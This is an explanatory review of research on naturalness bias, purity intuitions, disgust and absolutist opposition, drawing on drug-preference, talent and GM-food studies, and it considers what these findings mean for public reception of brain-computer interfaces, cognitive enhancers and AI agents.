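# Naturalness bias and public tolerance of AI agents, brain implants and cognitive enhancement

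## What naturalness bias and purity mean, and the technologies in question

Naturalness bias is people's tendency to favour what seems natural, even when this leads them to a worse judgement by their own standards. Psychologists have studied it mainly in food, medicine and judgements of talent. A purity intuition is the sense that an act is wrong because it defiles or degrades a body, a person or something sacred, whether or not anyone is harmed. Both could affect how the public and regulators receive AI systems that act on a person's behalf, devices that connect a brain to a computer, and drugs meant to improve thinking in healthy people.

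Three people might each go from remembering ten new names after a party to remembering twenty a year later. One might practise memory techniques every evening, another take a pill each morning, and the third have a brain implant. Even if the gains lasted equally long and nobody had side effects, many people would admire the practice, have doubts about the pill and feel uneasy about the implant. The implant is hypothetical for healthy people, but Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026) describes work by Michael Kahana and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania on an AI-guided device to treat memory loss.

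People may feel this unease because they suspect the implant is dangerous after all, prefer natural things, feel that the person who practised earned the result, or are horrified by the idea of opening a skull. A survey answer of "I'm against it" does not show which of these reasons applies.

### Naturalness preference and its two motives

A naturalness preference means favouring something because it seems natural, even when an artificial alternative has the same measurable properties. Zhang and Yu (2023) define it slightly more broadly in *The Concept, Manifestations, and Causes of Naturalness Preference*, as a tendency to value things and people that came about with little human intervention. They apply it to environments, objects and human abilities.

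Naturalness in this sense comes in degrees. Zhang and Yu put natural objects at the top of a scale, handmade goods in the middle and machine-made goods at the bottom. Researchers therefore work with perceived unnaturalness, the degree to which people say a product, act or technology is unnatural. This rating need not reflect a physical difference. For example, Zhang and Yu point out that people find breeding farm animals more natural than gene editing, though both change genes.

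The preference can have two motives. The instrumental motive is the belief that natural things are safer, healthier, tastier or better for the environment. The ideational motive is the view that natural things are right, beautiful or sacred in themselves. An experimenter can tell the two apart by stating that the natural and artificial versions are identical in every way that matters and seeing whether the preference survives. If it does, and people believed the statement, expected benefits can't fully explain the preference. Zhang and Yu interpret the experiments as showing that the ideational motive is the stronger of the two.

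The instrumental motive does not always lead people to prefer natural products. Sydney Scott, who studies consumer choice at Washington University in St. Louis, found that people tend to think natural medicines are safer but weaker. According to WashU's *how morals influence food health decisions* (2026), people like natural products for preventing disease but are more willing to take something "unnatural", such as insulin or an antibiotic, once they are ill. Illness weakens the preference for natural products but does not reverse it. In Verasight's *Natural or synthetic* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, 58% preferred the natural drug in a treatment scenario, about 17% preferred the synthetic one, and a quarter had no preference.

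The distinction can help predict whether evidence of safety will change someone's mind. A good trial showing that brain implants are safe should soften an instrumental objection to them, but it gives no reason to drop an ideational one, because that objection doesn't depend on safety.

A preference for natural things becomes a naturalness bias when it defeats the person's own aims, as when a patient who wants the most effective drug picks a weaker one because it comes from a plant. A buyer who pays extra for a hand-knitted jumper because she likes the thought of someone knitting it is not making a mistake, since she gets what she paid for. *The naturalness bias* (Meier, Dillard and Lappas, 2026) reports that some people prefer a natural drug even when it is objectively less safe or effective. That choice alone does not prove bias, because a patient might knowingly trade a little safety for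 something else she values. Showing bias requires some evidence of what she wanted.

In *Actually, natural is neutral*, Scott and Rozin dispute the instrumental belief, arguing that neither theory nor data supports the idea that natural things are generally better for human welfare. If they are right, the belief does not hold as a general rule, but it may still help a shopper choose between a food people have eaten for centuries and an additive with no track record.

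Some authors use "naturalness bias" more narrowly, to mean a preference for inborn talent over effort. In the studies that Zhang and Yu review, people say they value hard work but judge a gifted musician more likely to succeed and more worth hiring than one who achieved as much through training. The psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay measured this preference in 2016. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Prefer Hiring “Naturals” Over Hardworking “Strivers”*, expert evaluators would give up 4.52 years of leadership experience, 28.30 IQ points and $39,143 in accrued capital to back an entrepreneur who seemed to be a natural. For an investor who only wants returns, this preference is a bias unless the label predicts returns well enough to make up for the loss.

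On this narrower usage, many people would rank someone born with an excellent memory above someone who developed one through practice. People also judge some kinds of effort to be less natural than others. Zhang and Yu cite research in which people judged athletes' use of steroids both unnatural and immoral, and judged cosmetic surgery a less natural route to good looks than diet or exercise. Taking a pill to improve memory seems quite similar to taking steroids.

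### Purity, disgust and refusing to weigh consequences

Purity intuitions are about what an act does to something that people regard as clean, whole or sacred, and people often object to something touching or entering it. This is different from objecting to something because it is artificial. Nobody thinks that a plastic chair defiles the person sitting on it, and someone can defile a grave using only natural materials.

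The two reactions overlap when people treat nature itself as sacred. Scott argues in WashU that many people see genetic engineering as a violation of this sacredness, and see even slight contact between a natural food and something foreign as contamination. People could easily see the human body the same way. Zhang and Yu connect resistance to implants with a Western worry that scientists are "playing God", and with the Chinese teaching that a person's body, hair and skin are a gift from the parents. These explanations are tentative, and psychologists still dispute whether purity is a separate moral category or a form of perceived harm.

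Disgust sensitivity is a person's general tendency to feel disgust, not an opinion about any technology. Researchers measure it by questionnaire to test whether easily disgusted people object more to, say, genetically modified food. It is distinct from moral disapproval, since a squeamish patient may have no moral objection to surgery, and someone who rarely feels disgust may think it gravely wrong to desecrate a temple.

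Consequence-insensitive opposition, sometimes called absolutist opposition, is the position that a practice should be banned however great its benefits and however small its risks. Researchers usually identify it with one survey item. The version that Zhang and Yu reproduce states that gene editing should be prohibited no matter how large the benefit or how small the risk, and anyone who agrees counts as an absolutist. The item does not measure people's reasons for agreeing. They could have a purity intuition, doubt that the risks could ever be small, or hold a principle unrelated to purity, as many people who oppose torture do. Conversely, someone may feel that organ transplants are a kind of defilement but accept one to stay alive.

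Reactions also change over time. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and becoming a vegetarian*, describe moralization, in which a preference or practical worry becomes a matter of right and wrong. They compared people who were vegetarian for moral reasons with those who were vegetarian for health reasons, and they cite cigarette smoking in America as a recent case of moralization. They argue that moralization brings in the support of government and other institutions, which means private distaste could eventually lead to laws.

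### Agents, implants and drugs at the end of 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing files, with little step-by-step direction. For example, a chatbot drafts a letter for the user to send, while an agent can also send it. Agents now on sale write, run and repair software, operate web browsers and work through a person's email and documents. Agents do not enter the body, so if naturalness affects how people receive them, it is probably through a feeling that certain jobs belong to human beings. Zhang and Yu noted in 2023 that hardly any experiments had examined acceptance of AI from this angle.

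A brain-computer interface (BCI) is an implanted or worn device that links the brain to a computer, either reading brain activity or stimulating the brain. In March 2026 China's drug regulator approved the first implanted BCI for commercial use, NEO, made by Neuracle. Its electrodes lie outside the membrane that covers the brain, and the signals they pick up drive an air-powered glove that helps a paralysed hand grasp. According to The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device in world first*, patients must be between 18 and 60, have had a particular spinal cord injury for at least a year, and have lost the ability to grasp but kept some use of the upper arm.

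The results so far are encouraging but limited. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that all 32 patients improved at grasping. Fudan's own hospital led the trial. The article mentions no comparison group, and the one patient it follows closely trained for at least six hours a day, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the implant. Surgeons in Shanghai carried out the first commercial implantation on 13 July. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, cautions that most Chinese BCI companies are still doing research, clinical trials or early medical work.

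The American company Neuralink has a device that goes deeper but is at an earlier stage. A surgical robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain itself, and software turns the activity behind an intended movement into commands for a computer. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin LINK, which Neuralink calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell the device. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work so far. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and that the device does not restore movement or speech. Neither NEO nor Neuralink's implant is available to healthy people who want a better memory.

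Cognitive enhancement is the use of a drug, device or other intervention to improve a healthy person's mental abilities. Familiar candidates include methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy. Some students and workers take these drugs without a diagnosis to study or stay alert. The pill at the party and the implant are both hypothetical, since no drug on the market doubles a healthy adult's memory for names.

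### Treatment and enhancement

Much of the argument over implants and drugs depends on the treatment-enhancement distinction, the line between restoring a lost or impaired ability and raising a normal one. Almost nobody in the ethical literature objects to healing, but it is hard to decide where healing ends and enhancement begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) sets out three ways to draw the line.

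Accounts of the difference between treatment and enhancement can classify the same memory drug for a 75-year-old differently. On one account, the drug is treatment if the medical profession's standards endorse it. On the normal-function account, the doctor compares the patient with people of similar age and sex, and the drug is an enhancement if her forgetfulness is typical at 75. On a disease-based account, the classification depends on whether she has a diagnosable condition.

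Each account has a known weakness. Professions redraw their own boundaries to suit the society they work in. The normal-function account has trouble explaining vaccines, which everyone counts as medicine even though they raise resistance above the normal level. New diagnoses are easy to invent, so a profession can turn the enhancement into a treatment, without changing the pill, by naming "mild memory decline" as an illness.

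The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no technology is an enhancement in itself. The same ankle surgery can treat an injured cyclist or enhance a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Developers can therefore nearly always point to a medical purpose, and a general cognitive enhancer would most likely reach the market as a drug for neurological patients. Healthy people would then get it "off-label", for a purpose the regulator never approved. Some forms of non-invasive brain stimulation are exceptions, because researchers developed them on healthy volunteers before anyone used them on patients. But medical use usually comes first, so regulators will mostly have to deal with access and use, and will much less often decide whether to allow an enhancement to exist.

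The distinction between treatment and enhancement is separate from the one between natural and artificial. Insulin is an artificial treatment, while memory training in a healthy adult improves a normal ability by natural means. The ethical literature leaves such training aside because it mostly uses the word "enhancement" for biomedical methods. An experiment that compares an implant for a paralysed patient with exercises for a healthy student changes both the purpose and the means, so it cannot show which of them affected people's answers.

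### Approval, use and prohibition

Studies often use "acceptance" loosely for three different outcomes. Moral approval is the judgement that it is all right for someone to use a technology. Willingness to use is whether a person would use it themselves. Support for a legal ban is the view that the state should stop everyone from using it.

A person's moral judgement of a technology can differ from their willingness to use it. Someone may see nothing wrong with brain implants but refuse to have one, and a student may think that study drugs are cheating but take them in exam week. Rozin and colleagues found something similar among vegetarians. Those who avoided meat on moral grounds found it more disgusting than those who did so for their health, yet the two groups liked meat about equally, which the researchers had not predicted. Being wrong does not automatically make something illegal either,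 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the converse point that a law against doctors dispensing an enhancement would not by itself make it immoral to take one.

A ban is also only one of the ways public bodies control a technology. Oversight effort covers all the laws, staff, money, testing and attention they devote to this, and much of it goes into setting conditions on the technology's use. For example, China's regulator approved NEO for adults up to 60 with one kind of injury. A survey question about banning brain implants does not measure support for a rule like that.

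## Experiments on the preference for natural things

Most experiments on naturalness measure a mild form of willingness to use. People look at a natural and an artificial version of the same product and mark on a scale which they would rather have. They do not have to say whether the artificial version is wrong or should be banned. The advantage of this method is that the researcher can hold price, strength and safety constant.

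Some results below are expressed as Cohen's d, a measure of effect size. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Identical products with different histories

Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2004. They asked students and a representative sample of American adults about natural and artificial foods and medicines, then removed the usual reasons for choosing the natural version. Among people who had initially preferred the natural version, the great majority still did when told the two were equally healthy or effective, and a majority still did when told they were chemically identical.

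Rozin's group concluded that much of the preference was ideational, meaning moral or aesthetic. However, Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* evidence from Li and Chapman (2012) that most Americans do not believe experimenters who say a natural and an artificial product are identical. Someone who avoids a laboratory-made vitamin because she suspects it contains traces of solvent is concerned about safety, but the experiment would wrongly count her reason as moral or aesthetic.

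The 2024 paper also reports a survey of 301 American adults, with 24 items scored from −3 to +3. Scores above zero favour nature. The average was 0.66, and 85% of people scored above zero. But when an item compared two things that the researchers had declared equal, such as chemically identical vitamins, many people gave the neutral answer. Some answers also look careless, since 36 people did not disagree that a plastic toy gun is natural. The researchers kept these people in the analysis.

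Rozin's 2005 study, *The Meaning of “Natural”*, suggests why some people do not treat chemically identical things as equivalent. College students and adults from the Philadelphia jury pool rated how natural various things were before and after operations such as freezing, mixing, removing a component and genetic engineering. Chemical changes lowered the ratings much more than physical changes did. Contact with something unnatural also lowered them, and how a thing had been processed affected the ratings more than what it contained. If a bottler removed the minerals from spring water and then put the same minerals back, the water's composition would be unchanged, but on Rozin's account it should seem less natural because it had been processed twice.

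Scott and Rozin (2017), in *Are additives unnatural?*, found that adding pulp to orange juice lowers its rated naturalness more than removing pulp does, possibly because someone has to obtain an additive before putting it in, which means more human handling. Pills and implants are additions to the body, so people may well rate them as unnatural too, but ratings of orange juice are weak evidence of how people judge changes to the brain.

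### Preventing an illness and curing it

The most thorough set of experiments, reported in *Consumers Prefer “Natural” More for Preventatives Than for Curatives* (Scott, Rozin and Small, 2020), concerns medicines and household products. In the first experiment, 1,004 Americans considered nine problems, from scurvy to leaking pipes. For each problem, the same product could serve as a preventative or a cure. Half the participants imagined preventing the problems and half imagined curing them. The natural version was more popular for prevention than for cure in all nine cases, but the effect was small (average d = 0.27).

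A shopping experiment came closer to real behaviour. Scott and colleagues asked 800 people to choose one of 50 cold products, half of which were labelled as natural, and told them that some participants would receive their choice free. Of those choosing a preventative, 73% took a natural product, against 55% of those choosing a remedy for a cold they already had. Before seeing the products, people could tick a box to hide everything that was not natural. In the preventative group 46% did so, and in the remedy group 36.8%, which left them only natural products to choose from. Among the rest, who saw both kinds, about half must have chosen a natural preventative but only about 29% a natural remedy.

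Answers to the US government's 2012 National Health Interview Survey fit this pattern. Among people who used an alternative therapy for wellness or prevention, 65.3% said they used it because it was natural, compared with 39.8% of other users. This gap (d = 0.58) is about twice as large as the one in the nine-problem experiment. But nobody randomly assigned these people to prevention or cure, and all of them had already chosen alternative medicine.

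Scott and colleagues attribute the gap to the belief that natural products are safer but weaker. People give more weight to safety when they take something to stay well, and to strength when they are already ill. To test this, they asked 1,505 people to rate their preference between a natural and a synthetic drug for the same infectious disease, on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the synthetic drug) to 7 (strong preference for the natural one), with 4 meaning no preference. Some participants read that the natural drug was weaker and safer, some that it was stronger and riskier, and some read nothing about the drugs' strength or safety.

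| What participants read about the natural drug | Average when preventing | Average when curing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker and safer | 5.58 | 4.48 |
| Nothing about strength or risk | 5.27 | 4.89 |
| Stronger and riskier | 3.39 | 3.85 |

When the natural drug was the strong and risky one, people no longer preferred it overall, and they liked it better for curing an illness than for preventing one.

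These averages also allow a rough estimate of how much the word "natural" alone affected the ratings. Suppose the label adds n points to the rating and being safer but weaker adds s points. For prevention, n + s = 5.58 − 4 = 1.58 and n − s = 3.39 − 4 = −0.61, so n ≈ 0.49 and s ≈ 1.10. For curing, the same calculation gives n ≈ 0.17 and s ≈ 0.32. In both cases the drug's safety and strength affected the rating about twice as much as the label did, and for cures the label had very little effect.

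The calculation assumes that the two effects add together and that people believed the description. People largely did believe it. When Scott and colleagues asked how risky the natural drug was compared with the synthetic one, people who had read that it was riskier rated it 5.86 out of 7, and those who had read that it was safer rated it 1.99. This makes the experiment a better test than one that relies on people believing two products are chemically identical.

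The preference is harder to explain in the group that read nothing about strength or risk. These participants rated the natural drug as exactly as strong as the synthetic one and very slightly less risky, yet they preferred it by 1.27 points for prevention. People may rely more on the label when they have no other information. Or these participants may have answered "equal" because nobody had given them any facts, while still feeling that the natural drug was safer.

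Two more experiments varied safety and strength separately, using ratings out of 100 attributed to the US Food and Drug Administration. Increasing the natural drug's safety advantage raised the difference in preference between preventing and curing from d = 0.18 to 0.57. Increasing its disadvantage in strength raised the difference from 0.16 to 0.44. In one condition the natural drug was far weaker than the synthetic drug (10 against 90 for potency) and only slightly safer (90 against 80), yet people thinking about prevention were indifferent on average, at 4.02. Their indifference may reflect a naturalness bias or just caution. A version with the labels swapped could have shown which, but Scott and colleagues did not run one.

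Moral concerns make the preference for natural products depend less on whether a product prevents or cures illness. In a preregistered experiment (the researchers filed their plan in advance), 604 people chose a product for colds under two instructions. When they imagined wanting the best treatment, their preference for natural products averaged 5.29 for preventing a cold and 4.65 for curing one. When they imagined wanting the most ethical product, the averages rose to 5.71 and 5.33, a smaller gap. People who see naturalness as a moral matter may therefore give it up less readily when they fall ill.

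None of these experiments varied how ill people were. Scott and colleagues expect a cancer patient to accept a stronger and less safe remedy, but experiments on colds and vitamin deficiencies cannot test that. If the pattern extends to brain implants, the preference for natural things should reduce support for enhancement more than support for treatment. A paralysed patient is in roughly the position of someone seeking a cure, while a healthy person who wants a better memory has no ailment to weigh against the risk.

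### Harm from nature and harm from people

Naturalness may also affect how bad a harm seems. Rozin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rudski and others in which people saw disasters with unnatural causes as worse than natural ones, even when they were told the total consequences were the same. The 2024 survey reused three of these comparisons and added a fourth. Neutral answers were common on this type of question.

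People may call the oil spill worse because they blame someone for it, even if they have no preference for nature. A spill often means that someone was careless and may be careless again, whereas nobody is at fault for a storm. The experiment makes the damage equal but leaves fault and preventability different, so it is weak evidence that people misjudge the harm.

Other answers in the 2024 survey point more clearly to a mistake. On average, people thought 60.6% of the world's deaths were natural, while the researchers put the figure at 92%, based on World Health Organization data. Experience of natural disasters did not seem to change people's view of nature. The 120 people who had been through one, or whose friends or family had, averaged 0.69 on the 24 items, and the other 181 averaged 0.64.

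### Equal performances by talent and by effort

In *Naturals and strivers*, Tsay and Banaji (2011) studied the preference for inborn talent by giving 103 professional or conservatory-trained musicians short profiles of two pianists and a 20-second recording of each. The profiles differed in three sentences, which presented one pianist as naturally gifted and the other as hard-working. Both recordings came from the same performance by the pianist Gwhyneth Chen.

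On nine-point scales, the musicians rated the "natural" as more talented than the "striver" (7.23 against 6.86), more likely to succeed (6.95 against 6.68) and more worth hiring (6.99 against 6.64). They rated the "striver" as better at overcoming obstacles. Yet they also said they valued training more than innate ability. Tsay and Banaji see a contradiction here, but it may be milder than they suggest, because a musician can think that training matters most in general and still expect more from someone who has reached the same level with less training.

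In a follow-up with 184 people, the 78 experts again favoured the natural, by 7.02 to 6.39, while the 106 people with little or no musical training did not distinguish between the two pianists. Tsay and Banaji report the experts' preference as d = 0.79, nearly a large effect, but dividing the gap by their published standard deviations gives about 0.45, a medium one. The preference appeared again in a third experiment, in which each participant encountered only one pianist, so it does not depend on seeing the two side by side.

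Tsay's 2016 experiments tested the preference in business, where people might expect effort to matter more. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 212 people, and then another 383, heard a one-minute pitch from an entrepreneur called Charles. They rated him and his plan more highly when his profile described him as a natural rather than a striver. Another 294 people then chose between pairs of entrepreneurs who differed in experience, management skill, IQ, capital raised and whether they were naturals or strivers. About 60% preferred the natural.

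Tsay used these choices to calculate how much experience, IQ and capital the experts would give up to get a natural, and the novices' figures were similar. Each figure measures the value people place on being a natural relative to the value they place on experience, IQ or capital, so people who care little about an entrepreneur's IQ will appear willing to give up a lot of it, even if they care only modestly about talent.

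The evidence from children is mixed. Ma and colleagues tested 306 Chinese children, about six years old on average, and 352 young adults. They compared views of "naturals", who succeed through talent, and "strivers", who succeed through hard work. According to TheMilSource's *Talent or hard work?* (2023), the children thought naturals were more competent and warmer than strivers with equal achievements, while the adults thought they were more competent but not warmer. But *The development and predictors of a preference for strivers over naturals* (2024) reports a preference for strivers from age seven in both the United States and China, though the effects were modest. Children who expected hard workers to be more successful liked them more. Both results may be right, because Ma's team made the achievements equal, which removed a main reason to favour strivers.

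### Explanations for the preference

One explanation is essentialism, the belief that things have a hidden, unchanging nature that makes them what they are. Zhang and Yu argue that people think of naturalness as such an essence, which contact with artificial things can contaminate. This would explain why processing matters even when it leaves the contents unchanged, and why inborn talent seems more a person's own than trained skill. The best support is Rozin's 2005 study, but its participants rated how natural things were, not how much they wanted them. Someone can agree that bottled water is less natural than spring water and still be happy to drink it.

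Beliefs about safety have stronger experimental support as an explanation, because Scott and colleagues randomly varied those beliefs and the preference changed with them. Rozin and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which Meier and Lappas reduced the preference for natural drugs by telling people that these drugs were less safe. But Zhang and Yu describe research in which an explicit health warning failed to reduce people's interest in "natural" cigarettes. Safety also cannot explain why musicians favour a gifted pianist over a diligent one, since a diligent pianist poses no danger.

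Feelings may partly explain the preference for natural things. On this account, nature brings pleasure and calm, and artificial things bring fear or disgust, so people judge the two differently before they think about risks. The evidence is mostly correlational. In the 2024 survey, for example, people with more spiritual reverence for nature believed more strongly in its benevolence, with a correlation of about 0.54. None of the drug experiments changed people's feelings while holding their beliefs about safety fixed, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

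In their 2026 review, Meier and colleagues report that people prefer the natural version of drugs, vaccines, food, cigarettes, talent and lighting. They treat beliefs about safety as one cause and suggest scepticism about science as another. A related review, *Conspiracy beliefs and the preference for natural treatments in medical decision-making*, proposes that distrust of medical institutions might push people towards natural remedies, and that people who already like natural remedies might adopt conspiracy theories to justify the choice.

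The preference for natural drugs and the preference for natural talent may not have the same cause. Zhang and Yu think sacred values help to explain the first, but doubt that they have much to do with the second. The talent experiments therefore add little evidence that people will reject an implant because it is artificial. They are more relevant to whether people think an enhanced person deserves credit for what they achieve.

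### Applying the results to implants and AI

Nearly all the drug experiments offered a natural and a synthetic product side by side, usually at the same price. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that people might give less attention to naturalness if they saw only one product. A paralysed patient considering a brain implant is in that position, because there is no natural implant.

The stakes were also low. The largest reward in the drug studies was a cold remedy worth up to $20, and nobody who backed a natural entrepreneur could lose money. Most of the evidence is self-reported, and Zhang and Yu warn that people may give answers they think others will approve of.

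Most participants were Americans, many of whom answered paid surveys online. Zhang and Yu cite a 2023 comparison in which Chinese participants preferred natural drugs more strongly than Canadians and Americans did, and another study that found a stronger preference among Chinese Taoists than Chinese atheists. The size of the effects found in Americans is therefore a poor guide to opinion in China, where the first implanted BCI is already on sale.

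Finally, the experiments compare natural things with artificial ones, but brain implants, memory pills and AI agents are all artificial. To predict which of them people will resist most, researchers would need to know how unnatural each one seems and whether people most oppose the one that seems least natural.

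## Studies of disgust, purity and refusal to weigh benefits

The experiments on vitamins and cold remedies tested what people would choose for themselves, but opponents of genetically modified (GM) food often want the state to ban it for everyone. GM food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly. Psychologists have studied opposition to it more closely than opposition to any other technology that people call unnatural. They have spent a decade disputing whether opponents would reject GM food no matter how large its benefits, and whether disgust drives their opposition. The dispute matters for brain implants and AI because safety trials can address only objections based on risk.

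### A ban "no matter how great the benefits"

Sydney Scott and Paul Rozin, who also ran many of the experiments on natural products, began the dispute in a 2016 paper with Yoel Inbar, *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*. The paper reported a 2013 survey of Americans who matched the population on age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. They counted as absolutists if they disagreed with "I do not oppose this" and agreed with "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks ...".

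After the researchers removed inattentive people and 56 who had accepted both statements, 803 remained. Of these, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering. Absolutists made up 71% of the opponents (366 people) and about 46% of all 803.

The wording is awkward. People had to disagree with a negative sentence to register opposition, and the 56 contradictory answers suggest that some were confused. The statements also covered plants and animals together, so people could not say that they would accept modified maize but never modified pigs.

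Participants also rated their disgust, from 1 to 9, at four short scenarios, such as one in which a woman eats tomatoes that scientists have modified to stay fresh longer. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Absolutists also scored higher than other opponents on a general questionnaire about disgust sensitivity, though the gap was fairly small (d = 0.33). Anger did not separate the two groups of opponents once the researchers took disgust into account.

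For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins. Anger, but not disgust, distinguished absolutists from other opponents of these methods, which the researchers took as a sign that disgust has a particular connection with GM food. However, about 72% of people took the absolutist position on the fishing methods, so people may readily agree that something they dislike should be banned regardless of its benefits.

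Scott, Inbar and Rozin concluded that many opponents of GM food are insensitive to evidence. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*, objected that their main survey could not support any conclusion about sensitivity to evidence because it did not test it. Someone who opposes GM food on principle might still change her mind about whether it is safe.

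In a pilot study that came closer to a test, researchers asked some of 355 online workers to rate ten arguments for GM food, including its potential to prevent blindness and hunger, before they answered the absolutism questions. In this group 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who answered the absolutism questions first. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real fall of ten percentage points.

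### Perceived harm as a rival explanation

In a reply in the same issue, *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) argued that people judge an act wrong when they see it as harmful, and that harm is a matter of perception. On this view, a scientific consensus that GM food is safe does not show that opponents object for reasons other than harm, because opponents do not share the consensus. Gray and Schein posed the parallel question of whether the law should prohibit child prostitution no matter how great the benefits. Almost everyone would say yes, because it harms children.

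Gray and Schein then reanalysed the survey data using a regression, which gives each factor a coefficient for how strongly it predicts an outcome when the other factors stay constant. For support for legal restrictions on GM food, perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.49 and disgust 0.09. They squared these figures to get each factor's share of the variation in people's answers, about 24% for risk and 1% for disgust. Among absolutists, they put the ratio of risk's share to disgust's at more than 30 to 1. Perceived risk also predicted support for restrictions more strongly among absolutists (0.56) than among other opponents (0.41), although the link should be weaker among people who ignore consequences.

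The original authors replied that they had never denied that opponents see harm. In the research they had drawn on, a "protected value" is one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, and a grave harm is a common reason to refuse. They also corrected the arithmetic, because squaring coefficients gives each factor's share only if the factors are unrelated, and people who find GM food disgusting also tend to find it risky. A method that divides up the overlap gave 30% to risk and 8% to disgust, a ratio of just under four.

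The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In both analyses, perceived risk best predicts support for restrictions, and disgust best predicts which opponents accept the "no matter" statement. They disagree about cause. Gray and Schein think disgust leads people to condemn GM food by making it seem harmful, while Scott, Inbar and Rozin think people who already object tend to exaggerate the risks. A survey that asks everything in one sitting can't show whether the objection or the perceived risk came first.

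### Nausea, fear and feeling "creeped out"

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, questioned whether the first survey measured disgust. Psychologists traditionally define disgust as a food-rejection response involving nausea and gagging. In ordinary speech, "disgusting" can also mean frightening, annoying or bad, so a questionnaire that uses the word may measure several kinds of dislike.

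Royzman and his colleagues analysed answers from 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who completed three surveys three weeks apart. In one of the first two surveys, the students rated how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or touching someone's bloody cut. In the other, they rated how far each event made them feel specific reactions, including nausea, loss of appetite, a crawling sensation on the skin and being "creeped out". The third survey asked whether the law should restrict GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research regardless of their benefits and risks. It appeared to be an unrelated survey about politics, because the design was partly meant to disguise the connection.

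Ordinary "disgusting" ratings correlated with absolutist opposition to GM food at 0.25, which confirmed the earlier finding with a different questionnaire and a delay of weeks. Feeling creeped out also correlated at 0.25, but the measure built from nausea, gagging and loss of appetite correlated at only 0.03. Results were similar when the researchers combined all three technologies. In a follow-up, students mostly associated "creeped out" with unease about a possible threat, so Royzman and his colleagues concluded that the opposition stemmed from a form of fear.

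These are small correlations from a small sample. A correlation of 0.25 means that sensitivity to creepy things accounts for about 6% of the variation in opposition, and the margins of error for nausea and creepiness overlap. Opposition correlated most strongly with students' scores on a questionnaire about moral purity, at 0.35 for GM food and 0.46 for the three technologies together. This is weaker evidence for purity than it seems, because the students answered the purity and technology questions in the same survey, and one standard item on the purity scale is about whether acts can be wrong because they are unnatural.

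Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, responded that disgust is broader than nausea. It protects people from disease, and someone who sees an open sore needs to back away more than to gag. They also reported data from 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France, who imagined someone eating a GM apple or GM salmon and picked the facial expression closest to their own. For the apple, 23% picked a disgusted face and 19% a frightened one, while most people picked an angry or neutral one. For the salmon, 31% picked a disgusted face and 20% a frightened one.

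Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, suspected that short lists of emotions were producing the reports of disgust. They asked 922 people how they felt about genetically engineering plants and animals for food, and randomly varied the response format. One group chose between "angry" and "disgusted". Another chose from twelve feelings, with "grossed out" in place of "disgusted". A third wrote freely, and the researchers searched their answers for words related to disgust.

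| How people could answer | Absolutist opponents reporting disgust | People not opposed reporting disgust | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two feelings | 73.3% | 54.2% | 62.2% |
| Choice of twelve feelings | 6.7% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Free writing | 4.3% | 0% | 1.7% |

When people had to choose between disgust and anger, more than half of those with no objection to GM food said they were disgusted, so the two-way choice exaggerates disgust. When given twelve options, absolutists most often said they were suspicious (27%), worried (22%) or bothered (16%), and hardly any chose "afraid".

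The experiment does not entirely rule out disgust as an explanation, because Cusimano and his colleagues asked about genetic engineering as a practice, while the earlier studies asked people to imagine someone eating its products, which is more likely to disgust them. But if disgust were the main source of absolutist opposition, more absolutists should have mentioned it unprompted. Experiments that induce disgust also cast doubt on its role. Royzman and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of more than fifty of them, which found a very weak effect on moral judgement (d = 0.11) that disappeared after a correction for unpublished results.

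### What people mean when they say yes

In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* (2020), Royzman's group returned to the "no matter" statement in five new studies and found that most apparent absolutists had misunderstood the question, could not give a valid answer to it, or both. The statement asks people to suppose that GM food is safe and very useful. Someone convinced that it causes cancer may be unable to suppose this, and will answer about GM food as she believes it to be. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it validly, absolutism fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and beneficial, most were willing to accept GM food in that world.

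Screening out people who cannot imagine safe GM food gives a better estimate of how many people are absolutists in the philosophical sense, meaning that they hold a principle that overrides all consequences. But the people removed may be just as hard to persuade as absolutists, so the screening gives a worse estimate of how many people will go on objecting after the next safety trial.

German research also suggests that people use the statement to express strong feelings. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) surveyed 636 people using three absolutist statements for opponents and a matching set for supporters. One of the supporters' statements said that the law should allow genetically engineered plants however great the risks and small the benefits. Opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements on average, and supporters with 1.42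 of theirs, though probably few supporters would want a useless and poisonous crop on sale. Even opponents who only leaned against the technology agreed with nearly two of their three statements.

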